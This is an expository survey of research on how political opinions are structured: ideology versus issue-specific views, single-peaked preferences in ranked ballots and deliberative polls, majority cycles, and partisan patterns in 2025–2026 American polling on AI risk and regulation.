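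The method can also detect a strong ideological scale where one exists. In a comparable survey of state legislators, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation, against 15% for citizens on the same issues. These shares are not directly comparable with the classification rates for Congress, but they can be converted if opinions are normally distributed and a question divides people evenly. Somebody who knew each person's ideology exactly would then correctly guess which side that person took about 77% of the time for legislators and 63% for citizens, compared with 50% by chance.

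Respondents were more consistent about the direction of change they wanted than about its extent. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the seven options to three (left of the status quo, the status quo, and right of it), ideology's share rose from 14% to 20%, with the whole increase coming from instability's share. Because there were only two interviews, the model counts any real change of mind as instability, though such changes were probably rare over six weeks. People who took part twice knew somewhat more about politics than those who dropped out, so ideology's true share may be even lower.

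The second dimension in the table is nearly as powerful as the first. In 2009, Shawn Treier and Sunshine Hillygus used the 2000 American National Election Study to show that Americans' economic and social opinions formed separate dimensions. Many people were liberal on one and conservative on the other. When asked to place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale, these people tended to choose "moderate" or say they didn't know. In Britain too, *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2026 book, finds widespread issue-specific opinion alongside ideology in surveys that followed the same people over time, and concludes that such opinion also affects how people vote.

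### How extreme views can produce a moderate score

On a scale from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right), with current policy at 0, a hypothetical citizen named Ines favors policies at −3 on health care and taxes and at 3 on immigration and abortion. Her average position is 0, the same as that of her neighbor Omar, who likes current policy best on all four issues.

Yes-or-no questions can hide the difference too. Suppose a survey asks, for each issue, whether policy should move to −2 and whether it should move to 2. A yes to the first question or a no to the second counts as a liberal answer.

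| Issue | Ines's favorite | Ines: move to −2? | Ines: move to 2? | Omar: move to −2? | Omar: move to 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | −3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taxes | −3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Immigration | 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abortion | 3 | No | Yes | No | No |

Omar and Ines each give four liberal and four conservative answers, so a simple count classifies both as moderates. But a party that kept all four policies at 0 would match Omar's views on every issue and Ines's on none, while a far-left party would match hers on two. Broockman argued in 2016 that many citizens with middling scores are like Ines, and that few people support centrist policies when a survey offers them.

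Omar's answers do fit a one-dimensional model, because he turns down large moves in both directions. With enough questions, researchers can use such patterns to tell the two apart. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, attempted this with surveys of more than 280,000 Americans from 2012 to 2018, and with a smaller survey in 2010 that asked 133 policy questions. Their model assigns each person to whichever of three types best explains the answers. The probability that person i says yes to question j is:

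- for one-dimensional people, Λ(β_j(x_i − α_j)), where x_i is the person's position, α_j is the question's cutting point, β_j is how sharply the question divides people and Λ turns the result into a probability;
- for people with other kinds of real opinions, λ_j, which is the same for everyone of this type;
- for inattentive people, 0.5.

Fowler and colleagues classified about three-quarters of Americans as having one-dimensional views, including many with positions near the middle. They estimated that about one in five people hold real opinions that the scale does not describe well, as quoted in *Why Moderates Rule*, a blog post about the paper by Exploring the Problem Space. The researchers concluded that most apparent moderates are like Omar.

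This model's weakness is that it uses one set of probabilities for everyone with real but unusual opinions. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, show the consequences by simulating a survey of 2,500 voters and 100 questions. The voters' opinions lay on two correlated dimensions, which could represent economic and social issues. The model correctly classified voters who were liberal on one dimension and conservative on the other as unusual, but it classified those with the opposite combination as one-dimensional moderates. If it used its one set of probabilities for people like Ines, for example, it would count free-market supporters of open immigration and abortion rights as centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale found a similar pattern in most of the surveys that Fowler and colleagues used.

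The three-quarters estimate is therefore probably too high, and it does not show that most people in the middle want centrist policies. It is also compatible with a 14% share for ideology, because the model counts people as one-dimensional if the scale describes them better than either alternative, even if it predicts each of their answers poorly.

### Whether the links between issues have tightened

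Americans' political opinions have become more closely linked since Converse's time, but at first they aligned with party faster than with each other. In surveys from 1972 to 2004, Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman found that the correlation between an issue position and party identification rose by about 0.05 per decade on average, while the correlation between two issue positions rose by only about 0.02. People increasingly chose the party that matched their views on issues they cared about, without adopting the rest of its program.

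Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the series to 2016 and found that the links between issues had strengthened considerably after 2004. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, Kozlowski said that political divisions increasingly coincide with older cultural ones. Wattenberg, in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reports that the share of the electorate with ideologically organized opinions has risen greatly since the early 1960s. His count includes people whose positions on several issues are organized this way, even if they never use words like "liberal" or "conservative".

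Broockman's survey dates from 2014, so the low share of variation that ideology accounted for already reflects much of this tightening. The share might be higher in a new survey, but it would have to be about four times as high as in 2014 to match the share among state legislators.

### The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions

The best-known two-dimensional description of how values differ across countries comes from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker published a version based on ten questions in 2000, and Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed it further in a 2005 book. Researchers have since used the dimensions to test whose values AI responses resemble.

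One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end consider God very important in their lives, put obedience and faith ahead of independence when raising children, think abortion is never justifiable, are very proud of their country and want more respect for authority. The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, report being less happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, would not sign a petition and think people must be very careful about trusting others.

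Inglehart and his colleagues derived the dimensions by factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scales that can reproduce the correlations among many answers. They applied it to country averages and to individuals. The two dimensions account for about 70% of the variation in the ten questions between countries, but only about 40% of the variation between individuals. Two dimensions would account for 20% even if the ten questions were unrelated, since each dimension would account for as much variation as one question, a tenth of the total.

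The gap between 70% and 40% arises partly because averaging across a country's citizens, like averaging across many questions, cancels out noise and individual peculiarities. Two countries can be far apart on the map even when many of their citizens have similar values. Inglehart and his colleagues also chose the ten questions partly because they fit the dimensions well, so the two dimensions probably explain less of the variation across the whole survey.

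### What to expect on a new topic

Existing political or cultural scales should predict part of people's opinions on a new topic such as AI behavior, and much of the rest should be stable but specific to the issue. Opinions may at first be less stable than in Broockman's survey. Lauderdale and colleagues expect opinions on less prominent issues to be less stable, and expect ideology and stable issue-specific views each to account for less of people's answers.

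Opinions on different issues can become more closely related over time. Converse argued that most people learn which opinions go together from politicians and other opinion leaders, who present them as a package. A simple message can spread quickly. In 1960 nearly all Americans learned that John F. Kennedy was a Catholic, and this affected the votes of even the least politically informed. If parties took clearly opposed positions on how AI should behave, opinions that now seem unrelated might become correlated.

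Researchers could easily mistake noise for many separate dimensions of disagreement. Suppose that answers about two AI behaviors correlate at only 0.20, and that 45% of the variation in each is instability, as in the 2014 survey. If the noise in the two answers is independent, the correlation between the underlying opinions is 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36. To make this correction, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions at least twice.

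## How often ranked ballots and deliberative polls show single-peaked preferences

Ranked ballots allow a direct test of single-peakedness because each voter ranks three or more options. Almost no real set of complete rankings is exactly single-peaked, and many are far from it. Even so, majority cycles, which single-peakedness would rule out, are uncommon in large political elections. Organized discussion seems to bring people's rankings closer to fitting a shared axis, at least on unfamiliar issues.

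### What chance alone would produce

Some rankings are single-peaked on a given axis by chance. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, count them by filling in a ranking from the bottom. Last place must go to an option at one end of the axis, next-to-last place to an option at one end of what remains, and so on until one option is left for first place. With m options, this takes m − 1 two-way choices, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked on that axis.

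| Options | Possible rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 256 | 0.07% |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 2,048 | 0.0004% |

The last column also shows the minimum share of voters who fit the best axis. The share who fit, averaged over all possible axes, always equals this percentage, so at least one axis must match or exceed it. With three options, at least two-thirds of voters fit the best axis, however they rank the options.

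Finding one axis that fits everybody's ranking is much harder. If ten people rank three options at random, the chance that such an axis exists is about 5%, and with 100 people it is practically zero. Lackner and Lackner show that single-peaked profiles become likely when everybody ranks the options in nearly the same order. A perfectly single-peaked profile may therefore mean only that people hardly disagree.

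### One ballot can break the pattern

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler, 2012) gives an example of how fragile single-peakedness is. Many voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d, and many others rank them d, c, b, a. Both rankings are single-peaked only on the axis a–b–c–d or its mirror image. Then one more person votes a, b, d, c, which differs from the first ranking only in the order of the last two candidates. Now a, c and d are each somebody's last choice, so no axis fits every voter.

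Researchers therefore measure how much they would have to change a profile to make it single-peaked. Here they could do it in any of three ways:

- delete one voter, the one with the odd ballot;
- delete one candidate from every ballot, either c or d (deleting a or b does not help);
- swap one pair of neighbors, d and c, on the odd ballot.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same electorate. In another example from Erdélyi and colleagues, 100 people vote a, b, c, d, e and 100 vote the reverse. One person votes a, b, c, e, d and another votes e, d, c, a, b. Deleting 2 of the 202 voters, about 1%, makes the profile single-peaked, and so does one swap on each of the last two ballots. Deleting candidates from every ballot instead requires removing two of the five, or 40%.

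A fourth measure lets the researcher cross out different candidates on different ballots. In this example, crossing out one candidate on each odd ballot is enough. This measure suits cases where voters have a personal grudge against a candidate or rank their least favorite candidates carelessly. Deleting a candidate for everybody makes more sense if that candidate is little known or stands for something unrelated to the main dispute. Elkind and colleagues also give the example of a vote on tax rates in which many voters reject the current rate on principle because it is the current one. If that rate is deleted, the voters' rankings of the other rates might all be single-peaked.

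### How far real rankings are from single-peaked

Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile of complete rankings when Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh described it in 2017. Its data include political ballots and rankings of films and types of sushi. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, cite an earlier study by Mattei in which 0.03% of three- and four-option contests built from Netflix data were single-peaked. They also cite work by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues that found no evidence of single-peaked preferences in five-candidate presidential elections of the American Psychological Association.

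Boehmer and Schaar assembled a much larger collection. They drew 500 contests from each of 12 groups of data, with 15 options and 30 rankings per contest. Only 1.3% of the contests were single-peaked. About half were still not single-peaked after removing 23 of the 30 rankings, chosen as well as possible. Removing options worked slightly better, but removing 10 of the 15 was still not enough in more than 40% of the contests.

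These results are weak evidence about human disagreement because few of the rankings express anybody's opinion. In one group of data, each "voter" is a week and the "ballot" is that week's ranking of professional fighters. In others, the ballots are laps of a Formula 1 race or measures of the quality of life in different cities. Of the 79 single-peaked contests, 77 came from the fighter rankings, which change little from week to week. On average, all the rankings in one of those 77 contests put 89% of the pairs of fighters in the same order. Lackner and Lackner's results would lead one to expect this near-unanimous kind of single-peakedness.

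Irish elections provide better evidence, since voters there rank candidates by hand and some rank all of them. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) studies ballots from two Dublin constituencies in the 2002 general election. It presents a program that finds the axis on which the most voters' rankings are single-peaked, and extends it to search for pairs of axes that fit many voters.

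| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete ballots | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Fit the best single axis | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Fit the best pair of axes found | 65.7% | 47.3% |
| Same pair, crossing out up to one candidate per ballot | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| Same pair, up to two | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Same pair, up to three | 100% | 99.5% |

Voters were far from sharing one axis, and they did not fall into a few groups with an axis each. No axis fit more than 109 voters in Dublin West or 14 in Dublin North, so covering every voter would take at least 35 axes in Dublin West and 262 in Dublin North. The program's method, which added the best remaining axis at each step, used 447 and 1,452 respectively.

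These ballots still show some one-dimensional structure. If 3,800 people ranked nine candidates at random, the best-fitting of the 181,440 possible axes would fit only about a dozen of their rankings, compared with 109 in Dublin West. With twelve candidates, it would fit three or four, compared with 14 in Dublin North. The ballots may also understate how far voters agreed about the candidates they cared about. A voter with firm views about four parties may fill in places eight to twelve with little thought, and a single careless choice there is enough to break the pattern. Only about one voter in eight in Dublin West and one in twelve in Dublin North ranked every candidate, and these voters may not be typical.

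The much better fit with two axes is weaker evidence than it seems, because two axes rule out fewer rankings than one. A voter must rank B above C only if B lies between C and the voter's favorite on both axes. In an example from Sui and colleagues with five candidates and just one such restriction, 96 of the 120 possible rankings count as single-peaked on two axes, compared with 16 on a single axis.

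The same thing happens with more candidates. If nine candidates stand in the order 1 to 9 on one axis and 6, 7, 8, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the other, 22% of all possible rankings are single-peaked, compared with 0.07% on one axis. A similar arrangement of twelve candidates allows 4%. The two-axis result for Dublin West is thus about three times the share that random ballots would give, and the result for Dublin North about eleven times. These gaps indicate real structure in the ballots, but the looser condition could account for most of the rise from 2.9% to 65.7% in Dublin West. Elkind and colleagues make a similar point about these results. Two-dimensional single-peakedness also does not prevent majority cycles.

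### What happens when people discuss an issue first

Voters who have never discussed an issue may have no common way of thinking about it. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used deliberative polls to test whether discussion gives them one. In these polls, organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the original questions again.

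In nine such polls, six of them for Texas electric utilities, participants ranked three to five options on a total of 13 issues. For each issue, List and colleagues found the axis along which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, and recorded the share who did. They did this separately before and after the discussion, so the axis could change. In the table, the chance floor is the share that the best axis must reach for any set of rankings without ties.

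| Issue | Options | Chance floor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity policies (average of six polls) | 4 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Sharing tax revenue among towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Texas electricity goals (one poll) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Texas electricity goals (average of two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 35% |
| Airport service, New Haven | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
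| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It rose by about 14 points on electricity policies and revenue sharing, which had received little public attention, and by about 12 on the broader goals of electricity planning. It did not rise on average on the three issues people had already heard a lot about. The British figure could fall below the floor because some people were indifferent between options.

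The share of people who fitted one axis rose most on revenue sharing in New Haven, where the options had an obvious order: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. That order was the best axis before and after the discussion. The share also rose on the electricity goals, such as low cost, a clean environment and new jobs, even though they had no obvious order.

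Participants' first choices became slightly more spread out on average, and became more concentrated on only 4 of the 13 issues, so the increase in single-peakedness was not simply a result of people coming to agree. An experiment in the New Haven poll suggests that discussion caused the increase. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. In both groups, all or most of the increase on revenue sharing came while they were discussing it.

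List and colleagues also split participants on ten of the issues by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share who fitted the best axis rose by an average of 15 percentage points among the better informed and 5 among the others. On the Australian head of state, it rose from 79% to 88% among the better informed and fell from 86% to 68% among the others.

The Australian result shows how single-peakedness can fall when the axis changes. The options were a president elected by the people, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before the discussion, the elected president was in the middle of the best-fitting axis and was the Condorcet winner. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and was the Condorcet winner. Many of the less informed participants kept rankings that fitted the old axis but were not single-peaked on the new one.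 Among people from the original sample who did not attend the weekend, the axis and the winner were unchanged when they were interviewed again.

These results fit the idea that discussion creates a shared axis, but a simpler possibility is that it reduces random answers. Converse argued that many people answer questions about unfamiliar issues almost at random, and a random ranking of four options fits a given axis a third of the time. If everybody with a real opinion about revenue sharing already agreed on the axis, a fall in random answers from 73% of participants to 30% would produce the entire rise from 52% to 80%. Under either explanation, people's first answers about an unfamiliar subject can make their considered preferences look less orderly than they are.

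### How much people must agree on

List and colleagues distinguish agreement about what to do from meta-agreement, or agreement about what the choice is about. They describe it in three steps, using the choice of a fuel as an example. People first settle on a common question, such as how much extra to pay for cleaner power. They then put the options in the same order, from coal, which is cheap and dirty, to gas, which is cleaner and costs more, to wind, which is cleanest and costs the most. Finally, each person picks a favorite and ranks the others by their distance from it in that order.

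The philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello argued in 2013 that, once all these conditions are spelled out, meta-agreement is very demanding and leaves little room for people with different values. In the fuel example, someone who understands the issue and accepts every fact about cost and pollution may still worry most about relying on imported gas. She may rank coal first, wind second and gas last, which doesn't fit the axis. To bring her into line, others in the discussion would have to persuade her to set aside a consideration she has good reason to care about.

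This objection is stronger against meta-agreement as a goal than against the measured increases. Participants' rankings can fit an axis even if they don't all think about the issue in the same way. List and colleagues point out that people might copy the rankings of politicians they trust, whose preferences already fall along a line. They doubt that this explains most of the effect, because the increase was larger among people who knew more at the end. But knowledgeable people are better at picking up such cues, so their larger increase could also come from copying.

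In 2021, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy published computer simulations that tested the theory. In their model, participants hear one another's rankings and revise their own toward them, while giving their own opinion extra weight. Discussion tended to bring the group closer to single-plateaued preferences, a variant in which a person may have several tied favorites next to each other on the axis. But when participants strongly favored their own opinions, discussion tended to create majority cycles rather than remove them, whether or not the participants had reached a meta-agreement. The simulations do not show how real people behave, but it is plausible that people in a heated dispute would strongly favor their own opinions.

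Rad and Roy had reason to consider ties, because ties can undo the guarantee against majority cycles that single-peakedness provides. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five voters and the axis a–b–c. One voter ranks b, a, c and two rank c, b, a. The other two rank a first and are indifferent between b and c. Every ballot would be single-peaked if these last two voters broke their tie in favor of b. With the ties left unbroken, the majority preferences form a cycle, since b beats a by three votes to two, a beats c by three to two, and c beats b by two to one.

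### Why cycles are rare anyway

Majority cycles appear to be uncommon even though preferences are seldom single-peaked. The deliberative polls had a Condorcet winner on all 13 issues, both before and after discussion, even where the best axis fit only 24% of participants. Adrian van Deemen and Noël Vergunst found no cycle in survey data from several Dutch national elections.

Counts that mix all kinds of elections are less reassuring. In a 2014 review, van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections from 37 studies, or 9.4%. That rate is not low by itself, since a large electorate that ranked three options at random would have a cycle about 9% of the time. But the count also includes small committees, and researchers may be more likely to write about an election if it had a cycle.

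Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune studied 182 American ranked-choice elections for public office from 2004 to 2022 and found a Condorcet winner in almost all of them. One exception was the 2021 race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis City Council, where Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab in the final round by fewer than 20 votes. The ballots showed that Arab would have beaten the sitting member, Cam Gordon, and Gordon would have beaten Wonsley Worlobah.

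Part of the explanation is that a single voter can break single-peakedness, whereas a cycle requires majorities. Suppose three options lie on an axis x–y–z, and majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If the majorities that prefer z to x and x to y each contain 55% of voters, at least 10% of voters belong to both. These voters rank the options z, x, y, which is not single-peaked because the middle option comes last. So if only 10% of voters have rankings that are not single-peaked on this axis, at least one of the majorities in any cycle can be no larger than 55%.

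A nearly single-peaked electorate can therefore have a cycle only when some of its contests are close. For example, suppose that among 101 voters, 50 rank x, y, z, another 50 rank y, z, x, and one ranks z, x, y. All but one of them fit the axis, yet there is a cycle, with x beating y and z beating x by 51 votes to 50. The cycle would disappear if two or three people changed their minds.

This argument does not help with electorates like Dublin's, where nearly every voter violates the best axis. The likely explanation there is that departures from the axis mostly cancel out. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 voters rank nine candidates at random and the other 4,000 all fit one axis. Only about 40% of the ballots are single-peaked on that axis. But the random voters split almost evenly on every pair of candidates and will rarely shift the margin by more than 200 votes. If the other 4,000 prefer one candidate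 to another by 2,200 to 1,800, their 400-vote lead almost always survives. The majority preferences of the whole electorate are then the same as those of the 4,000, which contain no cycle.

Real departures from an axis aren't random, but they produce a cycle only if large groups have rankings that are rotations of one another, such as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. William Gehrlein reviewed the theory and evidence in a 2006 book and concluded that cycles should be rare in large electorates with few candidates, as long as voters' preferences share even a modest amount of structure.

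In Boehmer and Schaar's collection, 86% of contests had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% did when the options were cities and the rankings came from quality-of-life indicators. Those indicators often conflict, since big cities tend to have better health care but worse pollution. Some of the contests without a winner probably had ties instead of cycles, because each had an even number of rankings.

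For a developer choosing among versions of an AI system, this evidence favors looking for a Condorcet winner over assuming an axis and taking the median. A median rule removes the incentive to lie only for people whose preferences are single-peaked on the developer's chosen axis. In Dublin West, only 3% of the voters who ranked every candidate had single-peaked preferences on the best axis. A Condorcet winner can exist without any axis, and choosing it also gives some protection against lying. The developer would need people to rank or compare all the versions, and a small panel would be more likely than a large electorate to produce a cycle by chance.

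## American opinion on AI risk and regulation

Americans' views on AI divide by party on some questions but not on others. Large majorities of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to worry about AI in daily life. They differ more over whom they trust to regulate it, whether the government has done enough, and whether to work with other countries. Since 2024, the party gap in confidence in AI companies has grown, and Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI.

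### Answers by party

The table sorts poll questions with answers reported by party into three groups. A question counts as dividing the parties if the parties' shares for an answer differ by at least 10 percentage points. If the difference is smaller, it counts as agreement when at least two-thirds of each party give the same answer, which leaves little disagreement to place on a scale. Otherwise, it counts as disagreement within the parties. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and a few questions fall close to them.

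None of the pollsters in the table campaigns on AI policy. Pew Research Center's surveys appear in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. Fox News's poll comes from *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), and Politico's from *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) describes the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations. The other two sources are the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a University of Maryland survey that gave people briefings and arguments from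 both sides before asking their views.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Poll and sample | Source | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control is a high priority | about 80% of all adults, similar in both parties | | AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | Labow | Agreement |
| Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 77% | 83% | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Balara | Agreement |
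| The US should seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | University of Maryland, July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | University of Maryland | Agreement |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% | 51% | Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | Anderson and Bishop | Within parties |
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 36% | 41% | Annenberg, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Within parties |
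| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | Same poll | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Between parties |
| AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | Labow | Between parties |
| Trust the US to regulate AI | 54% | 36% | Pew, March 2025, 3,605 adults | Anderson and Bishop | Between parties |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | 53% | 65% | Pew, February 2026, 5,119 adults | Gottfried and colleagues | Between parties |
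| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 40% | about 60% | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Balara | Between parties |
| Slowing down is acceptable even if the US might fall behind | split overall, Trump voters keener to keep the lead | | Politico, September 2026 | Goddard | Between parties |
| OpenAI's reputation score | 12 points higher than among Democrats | | Axios Harris, May 2026 | The Washington Times | Between parties |

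Party is a weak predictor of people's views, even on questions where the gaps between parties are larger. Guessing a person's view on coordinating with other countries from their party alone would be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing that everybody favors it. Knowing a person's party would not improve guesses about their view on the pace of development, because majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast. If the parties are the same size, party accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers to that question.

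### Where the parties agree

Support for some kind of AI safety rule is very broad. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll of 1,202 adults, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards. *Common Ground 2026*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tested several proposals, including regulation of large-scale AI programs, in competitive states and districts. In nearly all of these places, two-thirds of both Republicans and Democrats supported each proposal.

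Advocacy groups get similar results. ARI (2026), a poll of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 71% wanted the law to require independent testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. According to the Miami Herald, 64% of Republicans, 63% of independents and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review before companies release their most advanced models. On the general principle, these results are no more favorable to regulation than Quinnipiac's, although advocacy groups choose their questions to suit their case.

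Agreement on separate poll questions can hide a conflict between goals. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents favored slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. These shares add up to nearly 150%, so close to half the respondents must hold both views. Quinnipiac did not ask them which goal they would give up.

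When pollsters ask people to choose, the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage risks, while 2 in 10 favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. But Politico's respondents were split when the question presented falling behind as a possible result of slowing down. Americans appear to agree on the first question and disagree on the second, although both are about speed, risk and foreign competition.

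The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* comes closest to the kind of evidence needed to test for a majority cycle. It gave likely voters each possible choice between no regulation, mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
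| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Standards beat both alternatives, so they are a Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. The answers also fit an axis from no regulation to standards to a ban. Anyone whose ranking is not single-peaked on that axis puts standards last, and so would choose no regulation over standards. Only 8% did, although some of the 14% who chose neither might also rank standards last.

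However, this is weak evidence for that particular axis. An axis with the ban in the middle would fit nearly as well, because only 17% chose no regulation over a ban. Both axes fit because most people agree that no regulation is the worst option. "Mandatory standards" could also mean anything from a short safety report to a license that few companies could get. People who agree on having standards might disagree over which ones to adopt, and their majority preferences might even form a cycle.

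### Disagreement within both parties

In Pew's June 2025 survey, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI and half was not. People therefore disagreed nearly as much within each party as in the country as a whole, so something other than party must explain who worries.

Opinions may divide partly by how often people use AI. The Annenberg survey compares people who had not used AI in the past month with heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. A positive number in this table means the first group named in the column heading was more likely to hold the view.

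| View, June–July 2026 | Democrats minus Republicans | Non-users minus heavy users | Under 30 minus 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | +5 | +25 | +17 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +22 | +8 | +4 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | +15 | +4 | +13 |
| AI will harm the environment | +21 | +8 | +32 |
| AI will harm education | +13 | +18 | +22 |
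| AI will harm privacy | +9 | −1 | +8 |

Sampling error alone could produce gaps of about 8 points between the parties, 10 between non-users and heavy users, and 11 between the age groups. Even so, explaining the gaps seems to require at least two dimensions, not just a single scale from AI's enthusiasts to its critics. If one scale explained all the answers, the groups furthest apart on it should be furthest apart on every question. But the gap by AI use is much larger than the gap by party on whether AI will harm the country, and smaller on regulation. The survey's spring wave shows the same reversal, with gaps of 7 points by party and 12 by use on AI's impact, and 24 by party and 7 by use on regulation.

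People who expect harm from AI may avoid using it, so these gaps do not show that using AI makes people more optimistic. About 7 in 10 people worry about privacy, whether or not they use AI.

Age groups do not fall along a single scale either, since the group most worried about AI is not consistently the one that most wants regulation. In the latest survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. But in the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 considered regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over, and 66% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. The Annenberg survey found little difference by age on whether the government had done too little.

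The 1,241 people who answered both waves of the Annenberg survey, about four months apart, gave fairly stable answers. The correlation between waves was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. These figures are comparable with the 2014 survey of prominent political issues, where about 55% of the variation was stable over six weeks. This stability suggests that the mixture of views reflects more than what Converse called nonattitudes, answers given without real opinions. The figure for expected impact leaves out people who weren't sure, which probably makes opinion look more stable than it is.

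Party accounts for less than 1% of the variation in whether people expect a negative impact from AI, so most of the stable disagreement on this question must have another source. This fits the general pattern among ordinary citizens, who often hold firm views on an issue that are only loosely connected to their politics.

### Whether party gaps are growing

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in general concern about AI has closed. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose steadily from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025.

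Confidence in government reversed. Gottfried and colleagues report the share of each party with little or no confidence in the following:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys. The simplest explanation for the reversal in the first row is that people trust regulation more when their own party is in charge of it. Their answers could have reversed even if nobody's views on the right rules for AI had changed. The 2025 Pew survey also fits this explanation, since 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the US. Among Republicans, a third trusted the EU and 54% trusted the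 US.

Opinion of AI companies has become more partisan. Republicans and Democrats had almost the same level of confidence in them in 2024 but were 12 points apart in 2026. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which the Axios Harris ranking first included in 2026, had a partisan gap of only 1 point, even though its dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models might have been expected to make it more popular with Democrats.

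Party gaps on policy show less sign of growing. Between the two Annenberg waves, the gap on whether government had done too little went from 24 points to 22, and the gap on opposing local data centers went from 18 to 15. Both changes are well within sampling error. Opposition to data centers rose from 49% to 61% of the public. Because it rose by similar amounts in both parties, the increase probably did not come mainly from Democratic politicians turning against data centers.

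Polls differ on how divided the parties are over the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) found in late May and early June that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, when Trump was arguing against a slowdown, but the polls used different questions and samples, so they do not establish a trend.

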